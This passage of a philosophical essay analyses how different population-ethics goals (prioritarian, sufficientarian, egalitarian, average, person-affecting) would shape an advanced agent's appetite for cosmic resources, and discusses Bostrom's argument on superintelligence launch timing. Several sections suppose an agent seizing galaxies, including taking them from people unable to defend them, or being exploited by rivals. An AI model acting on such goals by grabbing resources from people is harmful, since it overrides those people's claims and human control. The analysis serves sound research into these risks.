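For a fixed population, adding a constant to f doesn't change how outcomes rank, because it adds the same amount to each. But if an agent can create lives, the constant can affect whether the agent wants the universe's resources. Subtracting 1 from 1 − e^(−w) gives −e^(−w), which is negative for every possible life. Both functions favor moving the family to the city. But an agent with the first function has a use for every galaxy, because each happy life it creates adds value, while an agent with the second counts every new life as a loss, however happy. The second agent might still want the galaxies, but only to stop others from populating them.

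Adler (2009) says prioritarianism is straightforward to apply to future generations when the same finite set of people exists in every outcome, and trickier otherwise. Brown (2007) argues in *Prioritarianism for variable populations* that the simplest version is untenable when the population varies.

If f(0) is set at zero, prioritarianism can favour spreading welfare thinly over more people, which philosophers call welfare diffusion. Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, compares ten people at welfare 49 with five at welfare 100 when nobody else exists. The five have more welfare in total and on average, and are equally well off. But under the square root, the ten score 70 and the five score 50. The prioritarian plan for 1,000 units in the toy model is another example of welfare diffusion.

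Parfit replied that priority doesn't apply when different people would exist in different outcomes. Francis argues that this isn't enough, using an example that starts with ten billion people at welfare 100. Raising them all to 101 and adding a billion people at welfare 1 surely makes things no worse. Levelling everyone to 90 then reduces the total from 1,011 billion to 990 billion, but the billion worst-off people rise from 1 to 90, so a prioritarian will presumably approve. An outcome with eleven billion people at 90 is therefore no worse than one with ten billion at 100, although its total welfare is lower.

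The Priority View is supposed to ignore how people compare with one another, so prioritarians can't easily object to adding the billion people on the grounds that it introduces inequality. Francis seems right that prioritarians must accept some welfare diffusion.

Raising the welfare level above which a new life counts as a gain reduces the damage but does not remove it. With f(w) = √w − 2, that level is 4, and the best allotment rises to 4.79 units and the welfare of each mind to 6.55. The goal is still linear in resources, as the total view was when it had a threshold.

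### Priority that stops at a threshold

Sufficientarians think the worse off should get priority only until they have enough. The philosopher Roger Crisp argues that we feel compassion for the poor, but not for the rich when they compare themselves with the super-rich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reply. Suppose a life of 100 years is enough, and a drug could either let half the population live for 300 years and the rest for 100, or let everyone live for 200. It seems better to share the drug equally, even though everyone would have enough either way.

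Tarsney and Thomas count sufficientarianism as a special case of prioritarianism, since f can be steeper below the threshold than above it. In the limiting case, f is flat above the threshold, so extra welfare there adds no value. If the threshold is 8, each person in the toy model needs nine units. Eight billion people then need 72 billion units, which is less than one five-trillionth of what the Sun supplies.

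Whether the agent would stop there depends again on where f crosses zero. If each life contributes its welfare up to a maximum of 8, new lives still add value and the agent wants every star. If the agent instead counts how far each life falls short of 8, the best possible score is zero, and new lives can't raise the score above that. This second goal has a very small appetite for resources, but a world in which nobody exists also fully satisfies it.

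The encyclopedia describes another version, which gives absolute priority to people below the threshold and then adds up welfare above it. An agent with this goal could still use more galaxies once everyone had enough, but it wouldn't risk letting even one person fall below the threshold to get them.

### Who comes first

A prioritarian agent that had just acquired a large stock of resources would start with whoever gained the most value from the next unit. In the toy model with the square root, it would first top up existing people who have less than 1.62 units. Above that level, creating new minds is a better use of resources, because priority goes to the badly off and a new mind starts from nothing. The total view would top existing people up to 2.41 units before creating new minds.

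Lives with welfare below zero get much higher priority. The square root can't represent them, because it becomes infinitely steep at zero and no concave function can continue it from there. The function 1 − e^(−w) does cover negative welfare, and under it a life at −2 takes away 7.4 times as much value as a life at 2 adds. In the toy model, a mind with half a unit of resources has a welfare of −3.3, and giving it another half unit does over 90 times as much good as spending the same resources on new minds.

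The worst-off existing beings may well be animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open how to extend priority to them, but nothing in the formula restricts priority to humans. Tarsney and Thomas put the number of wild vertebrates alive today at 10^13 or more, and think it plausible that the average welfare of small wild animals is negative. Even if each vertebrate needed a whole unit, helping them all would take about one 40-billionth of the Sun's output. Priority for existing beings changes the order of spending a good deal but leaves nearly all the resources for other uses.

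### An argument for launching superintelligence sooner

Giving priority to the worse off can also affect how soon to act. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when existing people should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to be launched. An early launch is more likely to end in catastrophe, but while the world waits for better safety work, people die whom advanced medicine might have saved. Bostrom concludes that the best launch date is probably earlier if the interests of the worse off get extra weight, because they have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from a successful launch, and the old and the sick may not live to see a later, safer one.

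Bostrom notes that people in rich countries have more years left on average than people in poor countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

The conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. Giving priority to people with few years left favours the old, and so an earlier launch, whereas giving priority to people who have lived only a short time so far favours the young, who can wait longer. Bostrom rejects using years lived so far as the standard, with the case of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get the only dose of a drug. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it. On another view, a life is complete at about seventy and further years add little. That would make the best launch date significantly later, but Bostrom suspects that the view is appealing because old age usually brings poor health.

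Bostrom's argument is also open to doubt because it weights people's interests by how badly off they would be without the launch. Applied to outcomes, the prioritarian formula would also give great weight to how badly off people would be if the launch failed, and a catastrophe would leave today's children with the shortest lives of all. In Bostrom's own model, the best wait is longer when extra years of life have diminishing value, and a concave f has a similar effect. Bostrom also considers only existing people. An agent that gave priority to the worse off but also counted future lives would usually have the total view's reason to put safety far ahead of speed.

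### Equality and rank

Egalitarian views can recommend the same choices as prioritarianism when the group of people is fixed, but they make the value of a benefit depend on how others are doing. One kind subtracts a penalty for inequality from total or average welfare. Another, rank-discounting, gives the most weight to the worst-off person, less to the second worst off, and so on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how odd rank-based weights can be, using an example in which three people's welfare is weighted 3, 2 and 1, starting from the lowest. Able and Baker can have welfare of either 50 and 100, or 54 and 90. If Rick, a stranger on a distant planet, has welfare 70, the second option scores higher, by 392 to 390. If Rick has welfare 10, the first scores higher, by 230 to 228. Rick's welfare is the same under both options, so it is hard to see why it should affect which is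 better.

Tarsney and Thomas prove that this dependence on strangers can make egalitarian views behave like additive ones. If the background population is large enough and has a fixed distribution of welfare, a broad class of views with an inequality penalty rank outcomes as some form of prioritarianism does. In one such view, the penalty is the average gap between two people's welfare, multiplied by the population and by a constant α. Against a large background, a new life at welfare w then contributes

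f(w) = w − 2α × (average gap between w and the background lives) + α × (average gap within the background)

If everyone in the background has welfare zero and α is 1/4, a good life counts for half its welfare and a bad life for one and a half times its welfare.

The background can also determine where f crosses zero. Another of their examples averages a concave function of everyone's welfare and converts the result back into a welfare level. Suppose the function is the square root, and half the background is at welfare 1 and half at 9. A new life at welfare w then contributes in proportion to √w − 2, so f crosses zero at welfare 4. An agent with this goal could want resources as strongly as a prioritarian if the background is much larger than any population the agent could create.

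Rank-discounted views differ in whether their weights always stay above some positive floor. If they do, the view converges with the total view, at least for new lives no worse than the worst in the background population, because with enough people below them, all the new lives get nearly the same weight.

The exception is geometric rank-discounting, in which each person's weight is a fixed fraction of the weight of the person just below them. As the background population grows, it comes closer to giving the worse off absolute priority over the better off. For example, suppose the fraction is 0.99 and the background population is about 1,140 people at welfare 100. Adding two people at 99 is then better than adding one at 98 and another at 1,000. Tarsney and Thomas also derive what they call the Snobbish Conclusion, which they describe as crazy: adding one excellent life, just below the best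 in the background population, can be so bad that no number of even better lives could make up for it.

Geometric rank-discounting has the modest appetite for resources that people wrongly expect of prioritarianism. If each life in the ranking gets 99 per cent of the weight of the one before it, and no other lives exist, 459 equally good lives achieve 99 per cent of the value that any number of them could. If many other lives already exist, adding a life worse than the best of them will often make the world worse.

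## Average welfare and the lives that exist anyway

Doubling the number of equally good lives doubles the value of a world on the total and prioritarian views, but does not change it on the average view. In simple cases, then, an average goal gives little reason to acquire more resources once lives are about as good as they can be.

In Tarsney and Thomas's example, raising ten billion people from welfare 1 to 2 increases the average more than adding any number of new people at 1.5, because adding them always leaves the average below 1.5.

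The toy model, in which a mind with r units of resources has welfare u(r), which is always below 10, gives a similar result. Suppose 8 billion people have one unit each, which gives them welfare zero, and theirs are the only lives there will ever be unless the agent creates more. The best plan creates nobody, because every extra mind would reduce the others' shares. With 199 units each, everyone has welfare 9.9, which is 99 per cent of the ceiling. That takes 1.6 trillion units, or about one 250-billionth of what the Sun supplies. An agent sure of getting those units would turn down a gamble with a 98 per cent chance of getting the whole reachable universe and a 2 per cent chance of leaving everyone at zero.

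This modest appetite depends on the assumptions that no mind can have welfare far above 10 and that the agent can improve every life that counts towards the average. If either is false, an agent with an average goal can want resources as much as one with a total goal does.

### Which lives the average covers

*Average Utilitarianisms* (Hurka 1982) distinguishes six versions of the average view that cover the whole of human history. The version used so far adds up the welfare in each life and then averages over all the lives ever lived. Another averages welfare over the people alive at each moment and then adds up those averages over time.

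The two versions have different ugly implications. In a world where nearly everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one person enjoys only 900, the momentary version favours killing that person, who lowers the average at every moment. The lifetime version doesn't, because an early death would make the person's life worse without removing it from the average. But if past lives contained 100,000 units each and, after a change in the climate, all future lives would contain 90,000, the lifetime version would favour letting humanity die out, even though the best lives today would score only 1,000 on the same scale. The momentary version would favour carrying on, since a moment with nobody alive adds nothing to the sum.

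A version that averages only over future lives can also favour killing. *Killing and Average Utility* (2010) quotes Hurka's later reply that a principle for comparing populations was never meant to be the whole of morality, and that separate constraints should rule out taking lives. That seems a fair defence of the average view as a part of ethics, but an agent with the average goal and without those constraints could still favour killing.

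The momentary version also gives an agent a strong reason to want a long history, but little reason to want a large population at any one time. Suppose that nobody else is alive and that energy can be stored indefinitely. The agent could then keep a single mind alive at a time, replacing each with another at the end of its century. With r units for each life, a stock of R units would support R/r lives in succession, and the averages would add up to R × u(r)/r. This is the total view's formula, so the best allotment is again 2.41 units, and the goal is linear in resources, which means the agent would want to use the galaxies as fuel.

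Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, defends a related version that takes the average lifetime welfare of everyone born in each period, such as a year, and adds up these averages. Because it uses lifetime welfare, it doesn't favour early deaths. Unlike the ordinary average view, it also makes the happiness of the ancient Egyptians irrelevant to whether a birth today is good.

A worse problem is that the view can favour a change that leaves everyone with lower welfare. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, describe two people born in one period, with welfare 21 and 31, and a third born in the next, with welfare 11. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If all three lose one unit of welfare and the person who had 21 is born in the later period instead, the averages become 30 and 15, and the sum rises to 45. A goal that counts this as progress is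 hard to take seriously as a concern for welfare. The view is also difficult to apply across galaxies. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about the order of sufficiently distant events, so there may be no fact about which distant births belong to the same year.

The lifetime average over everyone who ever lives, which Tarsney and Thomas find the most plausible version, is the one to test further.

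### One mind that gets everything

Suppose that one possible mind would have welfare aR if it got R units of resources, where a is a constant, and that there is no ceiling. If Z other lives exist with a total welfare of T, the average is

(T + aR) / (Z + 1)

Every further unit of resources raises average welfare by the same amount. Dividing by the number of lives, however large, shrinks every gain by the same proportion, so the break-even probability is the same as on the total view.

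If welfare is linear in resources for every mind, a total-view agent doesn't care whether it makes one mind or a billion. An average-view agent would give all the resources to one mind, because each additional mind would lower the average without adding to the total. William MacAskill made this point in a written debate hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, and called the recipient "Mr Utility Monster".

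The philosopher Andreas Mogensen replied that, for a fixed population, extra resources presumably bring diminishing returns. MacAskill agreed that they do with present technology, but suggested this might change if people could extend their lives indefinitely and welfare were proportional to happy years lived.

In the toy model, the ceiling of 10 applies to a life of 100 years. If welfare adds up over time, a mind that lives for many centuries on r units a century gets u(r) from each century, and R units yield R × u(r)/r in total. The best plan is then one extremely long life on 2.41 units a century, with the same middling quality of life that the total view would give to many separate people. Hurka had already pointed out that the lifetime version prefers a life that is never more than barely worth living to an ideal life of finite length, provided the first life is long enough. People who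 like the average view because it puts quality ahead of quantity may feel that the lifetime version repeats the total view's problem by letting length outweigh quality within a single life.

Even if no mind could have unlimited welfare, an agent that aims to maximize average welfare might still want all the resources in the universe.

### Outnumbering the dead

Most of the lives that count towards the average are already over, and no agent can improve them. They belong to the background population, which consists of all the lives that a choice leaves unchanged. Suppose there are Z background lives with average welfare c, and the agent adds n lives with average welfare w. The average then rises by

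n(w − c) / (Z + n)

While n is small compared with Z, the divisor hardly changes and the gain is close to n(w − c)/Z, so doubling the number of new lives roughly doubles the gain. When n equals Z, the agent has achieved half of the greatest possible gain from lives of that quality, and when n is 99 times Z, it has achieved 99 per cent. The goal is therefore roughly linear while the new population is much smaller than the background, and saturates once it is much larger.

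Tarsney and Thomas turn this into a theorem: as the background grows, the average view converges with a critical-level view, on which each new life counts for its welfare minus a threshold. The threshold is c, the average welfare of the background. Suppose the agent can add either population X or population Y. Let N be the size of each and V its critical-level value, and suppose that V(X) is greater than V(Y). By the formula above, adding X raises the average by V(X)/(Z + N(X)), and likewise for Y. Cross-multiplying shows that the average view also prefers X whenever

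Z > [N(X) × V(Y) − N(Y) × V(X)] / [V(X) − V(Y)]

The convergence applies to ratios of value differences as well as rankings, so break-even probabilities converge too. Tarsney and Thomas credit Carl Shulman with sketching the argument earlier, in a 2014 blog post.

The theorem overturns the simple case of the ten billion people. Let X be those people at welfare 1 together with 100 billion newcomers at 1.5, and let Y be the ten billion people at welfare 2. With a background at average welfare zero, V(X) is 160 billion and V(Y) is 20 billion, and the formula gives a threshold of about 4.3 billion lives. Above that threshold, adding the newcomers is better on the average view as well. The verdict that numbers don't matter therefore holds only if the background is smaller than about 4.3 billion lives, whereas an estimated 100 billion humans have ever lived.

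### How survival can matter more than size

Tarsney and Thomas apply the theorem to the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the number of future people. They suppose that there are 10^10 people now, at welfare 1, and that 10^17 more, at welfare 2, will live if there is no catastrophe. They also assume that the chance of catastrophe is one half and that the background has average welfare zero. They then calculate how much welfare each present person could give up, per unit of probability, in return for a small reduction in the risk. The last column below converts this exchange rate into the reduction that would justify each present person sacrificing about 0.2 units, a fifth of their welfare.

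| Background lives | Exchange rate on the average view | Cut in risk worth a fifth of present welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 percentage points |
| 10^13 | 4,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10^20 | 2 × 10^7 | 1 in 100 million |

With no background lives, the rate depends on how much better off future people would be than present people, and hardly at all on population sizes. With 10^13 background lives, far more than the present population but far fewer than the future one, the rate is proportional to the number of background lives divided by the number of people alive now. With 10^20, background lives far outnumber all others, and the rate is proportional to the size of the future population, as it is on the critical-level view.

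The table measures how important survival is, not how much an agent wants resources. With 10^13 background lives, preventing a catastrophe is worth a great deal, but making the future ten times larger would leave the exchange rate at about 4,000. The same algebra applies to resources if the future population is the number of lives a given stock can support. With 10^13 background lives, and if we leave out the present generation, a future of 10^15 lives has 99 per cent of the value of a future of 10^17, so an agent would choose the smaller future for certain over a 98 per cent chance of the larger one. With 10^20 background lives, the larger future is worth almost exactly 100 times as much. An average-view agent could therefore care a great deal about avoiding extinction and have little interest in settling other stars.

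### From hungry to sated

The agent can also choose how well off the new minds are. Suppose the Z background lives have average welfare zero and the agent has k units of resources for each of them, or kZ units altogether. If every new mind gets r units, there are kZ/r new minds, and the average over all lives is

k × u(r) / (r + k)

Setting the derivative to zero gives r² − 2r − (2k + 1) = 0, so the best allotment is 1 + √(2k + 2) units per mind. In the table's last column, the agent chooses between its present stock and a gamble for ten times as much. If it lost, it would get nothing and the average would stay at zero.

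| Units per background life (k) | Units per new mind | New minds per background life | Average welfare | Break-even chance of ten times the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.42 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 10.4% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.25 | 28% |
| 100 | 15.2 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 142 | 70 | 9.7 | 98% |

For a linear goal, the last column would be 10 per cent in every row. In the top row, the average view comes close to that figure and gives each mind nearly the same allotment as the total view. As the stock grows, the agent gives each mind a larger allotment, because each new mind now dilutes the contribution of the agent's other minds to the average, as well as that of the background population.

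The average never reaches 10. When k is large, it falls short by about 28/√k, so halving the shortfall takes four times the resources. But the agent has 99 per cent of the attainable value once it has about 79,000 units for each background life, so its appetite for resources depends mostly on how many background lives there are.

### How many lives there are already

Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 10^11 wild mammals are alive today, and there were probably at least as many before humans took over so much of their habitat. If only a tenth of them died each year, which is very conservative for animals that mostly die young, then at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct 66 million years ago. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20. In *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, Tarsney assumes ten deaths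 a year for each vertebrate alive at a given time, which raises the figure to 5 × 10^22.

Perhaps a mouse should count for less than a person. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested a weight of one fiftieth, which would reduce the mammal total to about 10^16. A human has nearly 3,000 times as many neurons in the cortex as a mouse. Weighting by both lifespan and this neuron count reduces the total to about 10^13. Tarsney and Thomas object that such weights conflict with impartiality, and add that even 10^13 is a thousand times the present human population.

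That reply works for the question of how much survival matters. It gives much weaker support for a large appetite for resources, as the toy model shows when each background life has welfare zero. The stocks in the last column are for a single century.

| Background | Number of lives | Stock that achieves 99 per cent of the attainable value |
|---|---|---|
| Past mammals, weighted by lifespan and neurons | 10^13 | One 500,000th of the Sun's output |
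| Past mammals | 6.6 × 10^17 | 13 per cent of the Sun's output |
| Past vertebrates | 5 × 10^20 | 100 Suns |
| Past vertebrates, higher death rate | 5 × 10^22 | 10,000 Suns |

On Ord's figures, even 10,000 Suns emit only about two millionths as much light as an average galaxy. If the only background lives are those from Earth's past, an agent that aims for high average welfare would have very little use for the rest of the universe.

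Aliens could change that. The observable universe contains about 400 billion galaxies, 20 times as many as the part we can reach. Space also looks so flat that the whole universe must be at least 7.7 times larger than the observable part. The universe is therefore at least 154 times the size of the reachable part, with no known upper limit. If life arises independently in many places, at least 99 per cent of it is forever out of our reach. Tarsney and Thomas admit that this is entirely speculative, because the size of the universe is no evidence that anyone lives in the rest of it.

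Suppose, though, that there are 153 other regions as large as ours, and that civilisations have filled each of them with one neutral life per unit of resources. Counting one century everywhere, there are about 6 × 10^45 background lives. Even with every reachable galaxy, the agent would have less than a hundredth of a unit of resources per background life. Its goal would therefore be linear in resources to within 0.3 per cent over the whole range. For the agent, half of the reachable universe would be as good as a 50.07 per cent chance of all of it.

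The size of the background also determines whether an average-view agent has reason to hurry. If there are no aliens and the background is 5 × 10^20 past vertebrates, the yearly loss of one part in five billion of the reachable universe reduces the goal's attainable value by about one part in 10^21. With the alien background, the reduction is about one part in five billion, as it is on the total view.

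### Happy aliens and miserable animals

What the agent would build depends on how well off the background lives are. If they were all neutral and there were enough of them, it would build roughly what the total view recommends. If the aliens had an average welfare of 9, the agent would act like someone with a threshold of 9, who makes fewer and happier minds but wants resources just as much. The agent would have no use for new minds only if the aliens' average were at or above the ceiling of 10.

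The result is worse when the background lives are bad on average. Tarsney and Thomas think it plausible that the average welfare of past animals was slightly negative. If so, adding a life slightly below zero can raise the average. In the toy model, when a vast background population has an average welfare of −5, the best use of resources is to make minds with exactly one unit each, whose lives are neutral. At an average of −6, the best allotment falls to 0.81 units per mind, and each new mind has a welfare of −1.1. The agent would then fill the reachable universe with lives that are bad for the people living them, because those lives are less bad than the background average. I think this is a very strong objection to the view.

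Other agents could also manipulate an agent with an average goal. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way holds the average view and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy holds the total view. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of small creatures with welfare close to zero and send us proof. We would then have to act more or less as the total view recommends. If average welfare had been positive before, the new creatures would also have made the world worse by our standards. Tarsney and Thomas don't think this is a strong reason to reject the average view, since almost every agent can be exploited in some way. But a rival could use this method to turn an agent that was content with one star into one that wanted all of them.

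In the limiting case of an infinite universe with infinitely many background lives, no finite number of added lives can change the average, if the average has a definite value at all. Taken literally, the average goal would then leave the agent indifferent to almost everything. Tarsney and Thomas suggest a natural extension: compare only the finite parts that differ between two outcomes, and use the corresponding critical-level view. The average goal would then be exactly linear.

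### Counting only the lives one can affect

Defenders of the average view could avoid all this by leaving out the lives that nobody can affect. Philosophers call this a causal domain restriction. Under this rule, an agent aims to raise average welfare within its causal future, the part of the universe its actions could still influence. The ancient Egyptians, past animals and unreachable aliens would not count toward the average.

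This restriction would make the average goal easy to satisfy again, but Tarsney and Thomas have three replies. One is that it gives up the simple idea that we have reason to make the world better. If an act improves the part of the world in your future but makes the world as a whole worse, it is hard to see why the improvement should count in the act's favour.

They also show that two people who accept the restricted view, and who agree about all the facts, can work against each other. Ann must create either one person at welfare 0, who will be dead before Bob makes his choice, or one person at −1, who will live afterwards. Bob must then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob doesn't count that life and creates the one person at 6. Ann, who counts both lives, gets an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob has to count that life,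 and he gets a higher average by creating three people at 5. The average is then 3.5 for both of them, so Ann creates the person at −1. Yet both would have had a higher average if Ann had created the person at 0 and Bob had created three people at 5, with 3.75 for Ann and 5 for Bob.

This is a serious defect in a theory of what is good. It matters less for predicting what an agent might do, since an agent could pursue a badly designed goal.

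Their remaining reply is that a large background exists even inside our causal future. Most human choices, including how to spend a charitable donation, will have little effect on how many wild animals live at each level of welfare over the next century, and those animals will include at least 10^14 vertebrates. An agent capable of settling galaxies could presumably affect wild animals' lives, so they might not be in its background at all. Even if they were, one 50,000th of the Sun's output would achieve 99 per cent of the attainable value in the toy model. The restriction to our causal future is hard to defend ethically, but it would drastically reduce the appetite for resources.

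### When the agent is unsure who else exists

No agent knows how many aliens there are, and an average goal gives strange results under this uncertainty. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* starts with the strangest case, solipsism, which is the hypothesis that one's own mind is the only one. Suppose Ava holds the average view and gives solipsism a one-in-a-billion chance. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give 1,000 units each to 1,000 other people. If the others are real, the world contains 10^18 lives, and giving raises the average by 10^−12. If they aren't, keeping the one unit raises the average by 1. Given the one-in-a-billion chance of solipsism, keeping the unit has an expected gain of 10^−9, a thousand times the expected gain from giving, so on the average view she should keep it.

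An average-view agent that maximises expected value gives extra weight to every hypothesis on which few lives exist, because its actions would change the average more if that hypothesis were true. Solipsism is the extreme example. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that the alien civilisations in the 153 other regions exist, and gives a 1 per cent chance to a background of only 5 × 10^20 past vertebrates. In the toy model, getting the whole reachable universe would raise the average by about 0.011 if the aliens exist and by almost 10 if they don't. The unlikely hypothesis accounts for about 90 per cent of the expected gain, and on that hypothesis 100 Suns would provide nearly all of the gain. The agent's break-even probability for 100 Suns against everything is about 89 per cent, compared with about 1 in 10^18 if it were certain of the aliens.

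One possible solution, suggested by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, is to rank gambles by expected total welfare divided by expected number of lives, which stops small populations from dominating. But this rule can rank one gamble above another even if its average welfare is lower whatever happens. Suppose the first gamble leads to one person at welfare 10 if a coin lands heads and nine people at 20 if it lands tails. The second leads to nine people at 11 on heads and one person at 21 on tails. The second has the higher average in both cases, yet Thomas's rule scores it at 12 and the first at 19.

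Another response is to change the probabilities. *Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* appeals to the self-indication assumption, under which you reason from the fact that you exist as if you were chosen at random from all possible people. A hypothesis with a thousand times as many people then becomes a thousand times more likely, which cancels the extra weight that the average view gives to small populations. For an agent that started out 99 per cent sure that the aliens exist, the goal would be almost perfectly linear again.

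The assumption has well-known problems. Bostrom imagines a "presumptuous philosopher" who tells physicists they needn't test two theories of the universe, because the one with a trillion times as many observers is already about a trillion times more likely. Taken further, the same reasoning appears to make an infinite population certain. A commenter on the post also points out that the cancellation works only if the agent is sure of the assumption. If the agent in the toy model gave even a 1 per cent chance to reasoning without it, its break-even probability for 100 Suns against the reachable universe would return to about 8 per cent.

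## Person-affecting welfare and the needs of existing people

On the total view, it is better to create a new person at welfare 100 than to raise an existing person from 1 to 100, because the first adds 100 units and the second adds 99. This example, from a footnote in *Population Ethics*, shows why someone might prefer a person-affecting view. Without help, the existing person will go on having a life barely worth living, whereas no one misses out if the new person is never created.

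People who hold person-affecting views generalise from cases like this. They think one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, and that never existing isn't bad for anyone. This is the reasoning behind Narveson's slogan about making people happy rather than making happy people. The view can require a person to give up a great deal for strangers, provided they exist, so it seems unfair to call it selfish, as critics sometimes do.

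### Whose welfare counts

The narrowest version of the view counts only people alive when the agent chooses. A wider version, which the earlier formula expresses, also counts future people who will exist whatever the agent does.

For a choice as large as whether to settle other galaxies, the wider version covers hardly anyone the narrower one doesn't. As Bostrom explained in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste*, any action with a large effect on the future also changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so different sperm fertilise different eggs and different people are born. Under two very different plans, almost none of the people conceived later would be the same. The wider version mainly adds embryos and fetuses, which may become people either way.

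A third version adds an asymmetry: creating a miserable life makes the world worse, but creating a happy one doesn't make it better. Most people find this natural, because a life of unrelenting suffering is plainly bad for the person living it. But a wonderful life is presumably good for the person living it, and anyone who counts that as a benefit is close to accepting the total view. *Population Ethics* says that defenders of the asymmetry have struggled to find a principled reason to count the suffering but not the happiness.

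The asymmetry also has some unappealing implications. Suppose a world contains an enormous number of excellent lives and a few people with a rare disease that makes life not worth living. The simple asymmetry ranks an empty world above this one, because it counts the bad lives against the world but doesn't count the good ones in its favor. A more complicated version treats every happy life as incomparable with nonexistence. It doesn't rank the empty world higher, but it can't rank the flourishing world higher either.

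The asymmetry can greatly affect how much of the universe an agent wants to control. If a new settlement would contain a trillion happy people and a thousand people at welfare −5 each, the agent scores it at −5,000 and would rather leave it unbuilt. If rivals would otherwise build such settlements in every galaxy, the agent has a reason to control every galaxy to stop them. It could then want as much control as an agent that holds the total view, although it would have no use for the galaxies themselves.

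### Eight billion people and one star

Without the asymmetry, a person-affecting goal needs very few resources if the toy model is right about how much one mind can gain. The table shows the resources needed to bring 8 billion people close to the model's welfare ceiling of 10, at one kilowatt of power per unit.

| Units per person | Share of the ceiling | Multiple of humanity's present power use | Share of the Sun's output |
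|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 90% | 13 | 0.4 trillionths |
| 199 | 99% | 130 | 4 trillionths |
| 1,999 | 99.9% | 1,300 | 40 trillionths |

Counting existing animals as well changes little. Giving every wild vertebrate 199 units, which is surely far too many for a small fish, would take only about one 200-millionth of the Sun's output.

An agent sure of 199 units of welfare per person would gamble them for the whole reachable universe only if it had at least a 99 per cent chance of winning, assuming that losing would leave everyone at zero welfare. An agent that already controlled all the Sun's power would take the same gamble only if its risk of losing was below about 1 in 25 trillion. Past animals and distant aliens do not affect these figures, as they would on the average view.

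This agent gives a happy new life a value of exactly zero, so very small considerations could decide whether it expands. An agent that counted every new life as a loss would instead oppose expansion. If one living astronomer would enjoy seeing a colony around another star, this agent has a reason to build it, but another living astronomer's slightly greater annoyance would outweigh that reason.

The agent would also accept more resources if it could get them without giving up or risking anything, because welfare in the toy model never quite reaches 10. Its small appetite means it wouldn't risk much for the galaxies, but it could still take them from people who wanted them and couldn't defend them.

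### Lists that grow

An agent that makes many decisions over a long time needs a rule for who counts. It could fix its list of people on the day it starts, or add each newborn as others have children.

With a fixed list, the agent never needs more resources than the original 8 billion people require, and it needs less as they die. The drawback is that a child born the day after the list closes counts for nothing, even eighty years later when she is old and in pain. Few defenders of person-affecting views would accept this, since by then she is an existing person by any standard.

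If the list of people who count can grow, each new person counts from birth. The agent still has no reason to create people, but it wants another 199 units for each person others create. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, giving everyone 99 per cent of the ceiling will take the Sun's whole output after about 2,600 years. After about 7,300 years, it would take all the starlight in the reachable universe, though no ship could have travelled more than 7,300 light years by then. The goal's demand for resources can therefore grow from almost nothing to everything without any change in its formula.

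The agent's present and future goals also conflict because the list of existing people grows. Suppose it has 199 units for each living person and expects others to double the population. Today it wants the present 8 billion to have the whole stock, which would give each of them welfare 9.9. Later it will want to share with the newcomers, which would bring everyone to 9.8. So it has a reason to put the resources beyond its own later reach, or to discourage the births. Other people have a reason to create children if they want the agent to bring in more resources.

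### Do existing people want descendants?

A defender could reply that the view gives more weight to the future than it seems to, because existing people care about what happens after they die. Parents want grandchildren, and many people without children would be sad to think of humanity ending. If a person's life goes better when such wishes come true, an agent that served only existing people would help them have descendants.

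Existing people may have wishes about their descendants, but those wishes would have to be very unusual to require galaxies. If every living person wanted ten descendants with 199 units each, the total would be 44 trillionths of the Sun's output, eleven times the figure for living people alone. Someone who wants humanity to last may be satisfied with a few well-protected settlements. There are about two and a half reachable galaxies for each person now alive, and it is hard to imagine that many people's lives would go noticeably worse if their descendants got only one.

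The reply also depends on what welfare is. If it consists only of experiences, a wish about the distant future matters only while the person who has it is alive to enjoy the prospect. If welfare includes getting what you want, even after your death, the wish counts for more, but in the toy model it still can't raise anyone's welfare above 10. An agent with a growing list differs because it counts the descendants once they are born, and then considers their wishes for descendants too.

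Giving new happy lives any positive weight of their own would change the result. *Population Ethics* describes a weaker asymmetry, in which we have some reason to create flourishing lives but a stronger reason to help existing people. Unless the reason to create each additional life weakens as the number of lives grows, these reasons will together eventually outweigh the needs of 8 billion people.

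### Why existing people are in a hurry

A person-affecting goal needs few resources, but it needs them soon. Existing people are dying, and on this view no later success can make up for their deaths.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom first assumed that nobody now alive will live long enough to use the resources of space. Human extinction would then cut about 40 years from the life of each of the six billion people alive at the time. That would be a huge disaster, but similar in scale to world poverty and disease. Someone with a person-affecting view should then treat preventing extinction as one of several important causes, and choose between them according to where they could do the most good.

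Bostrom doubted that anyone could be so sure of the assumption. Researchers might find a way to halt ageing within our lifetimes, and because technological forecasts are so unreliable, he thought it unreasonable to put the chance below about 1 per cent. Even that chance would be enormously valuable if a person could also keep gaining from astronomical resources, which isn't obvious. But existing people would have to survive long enough to benefit. A total-view agent would be satisfied if humanity reached the stars in ten million years, by which time everyone who matters to a person-affecting agent would be dead. The person-affecting agent therefore has to balance the risk that a catastrophe kills people against the risk that they die of old age.

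About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 per cent of everyone alive. If all of them could otherwise have had the best life available, a year's delay loses about 0.8 per cent of what a person-affecting goal could achieve. A total-view agent loses only one part in five billion a year to the expansion of space, about 40 million times less.

### Gambling for 1,400 years

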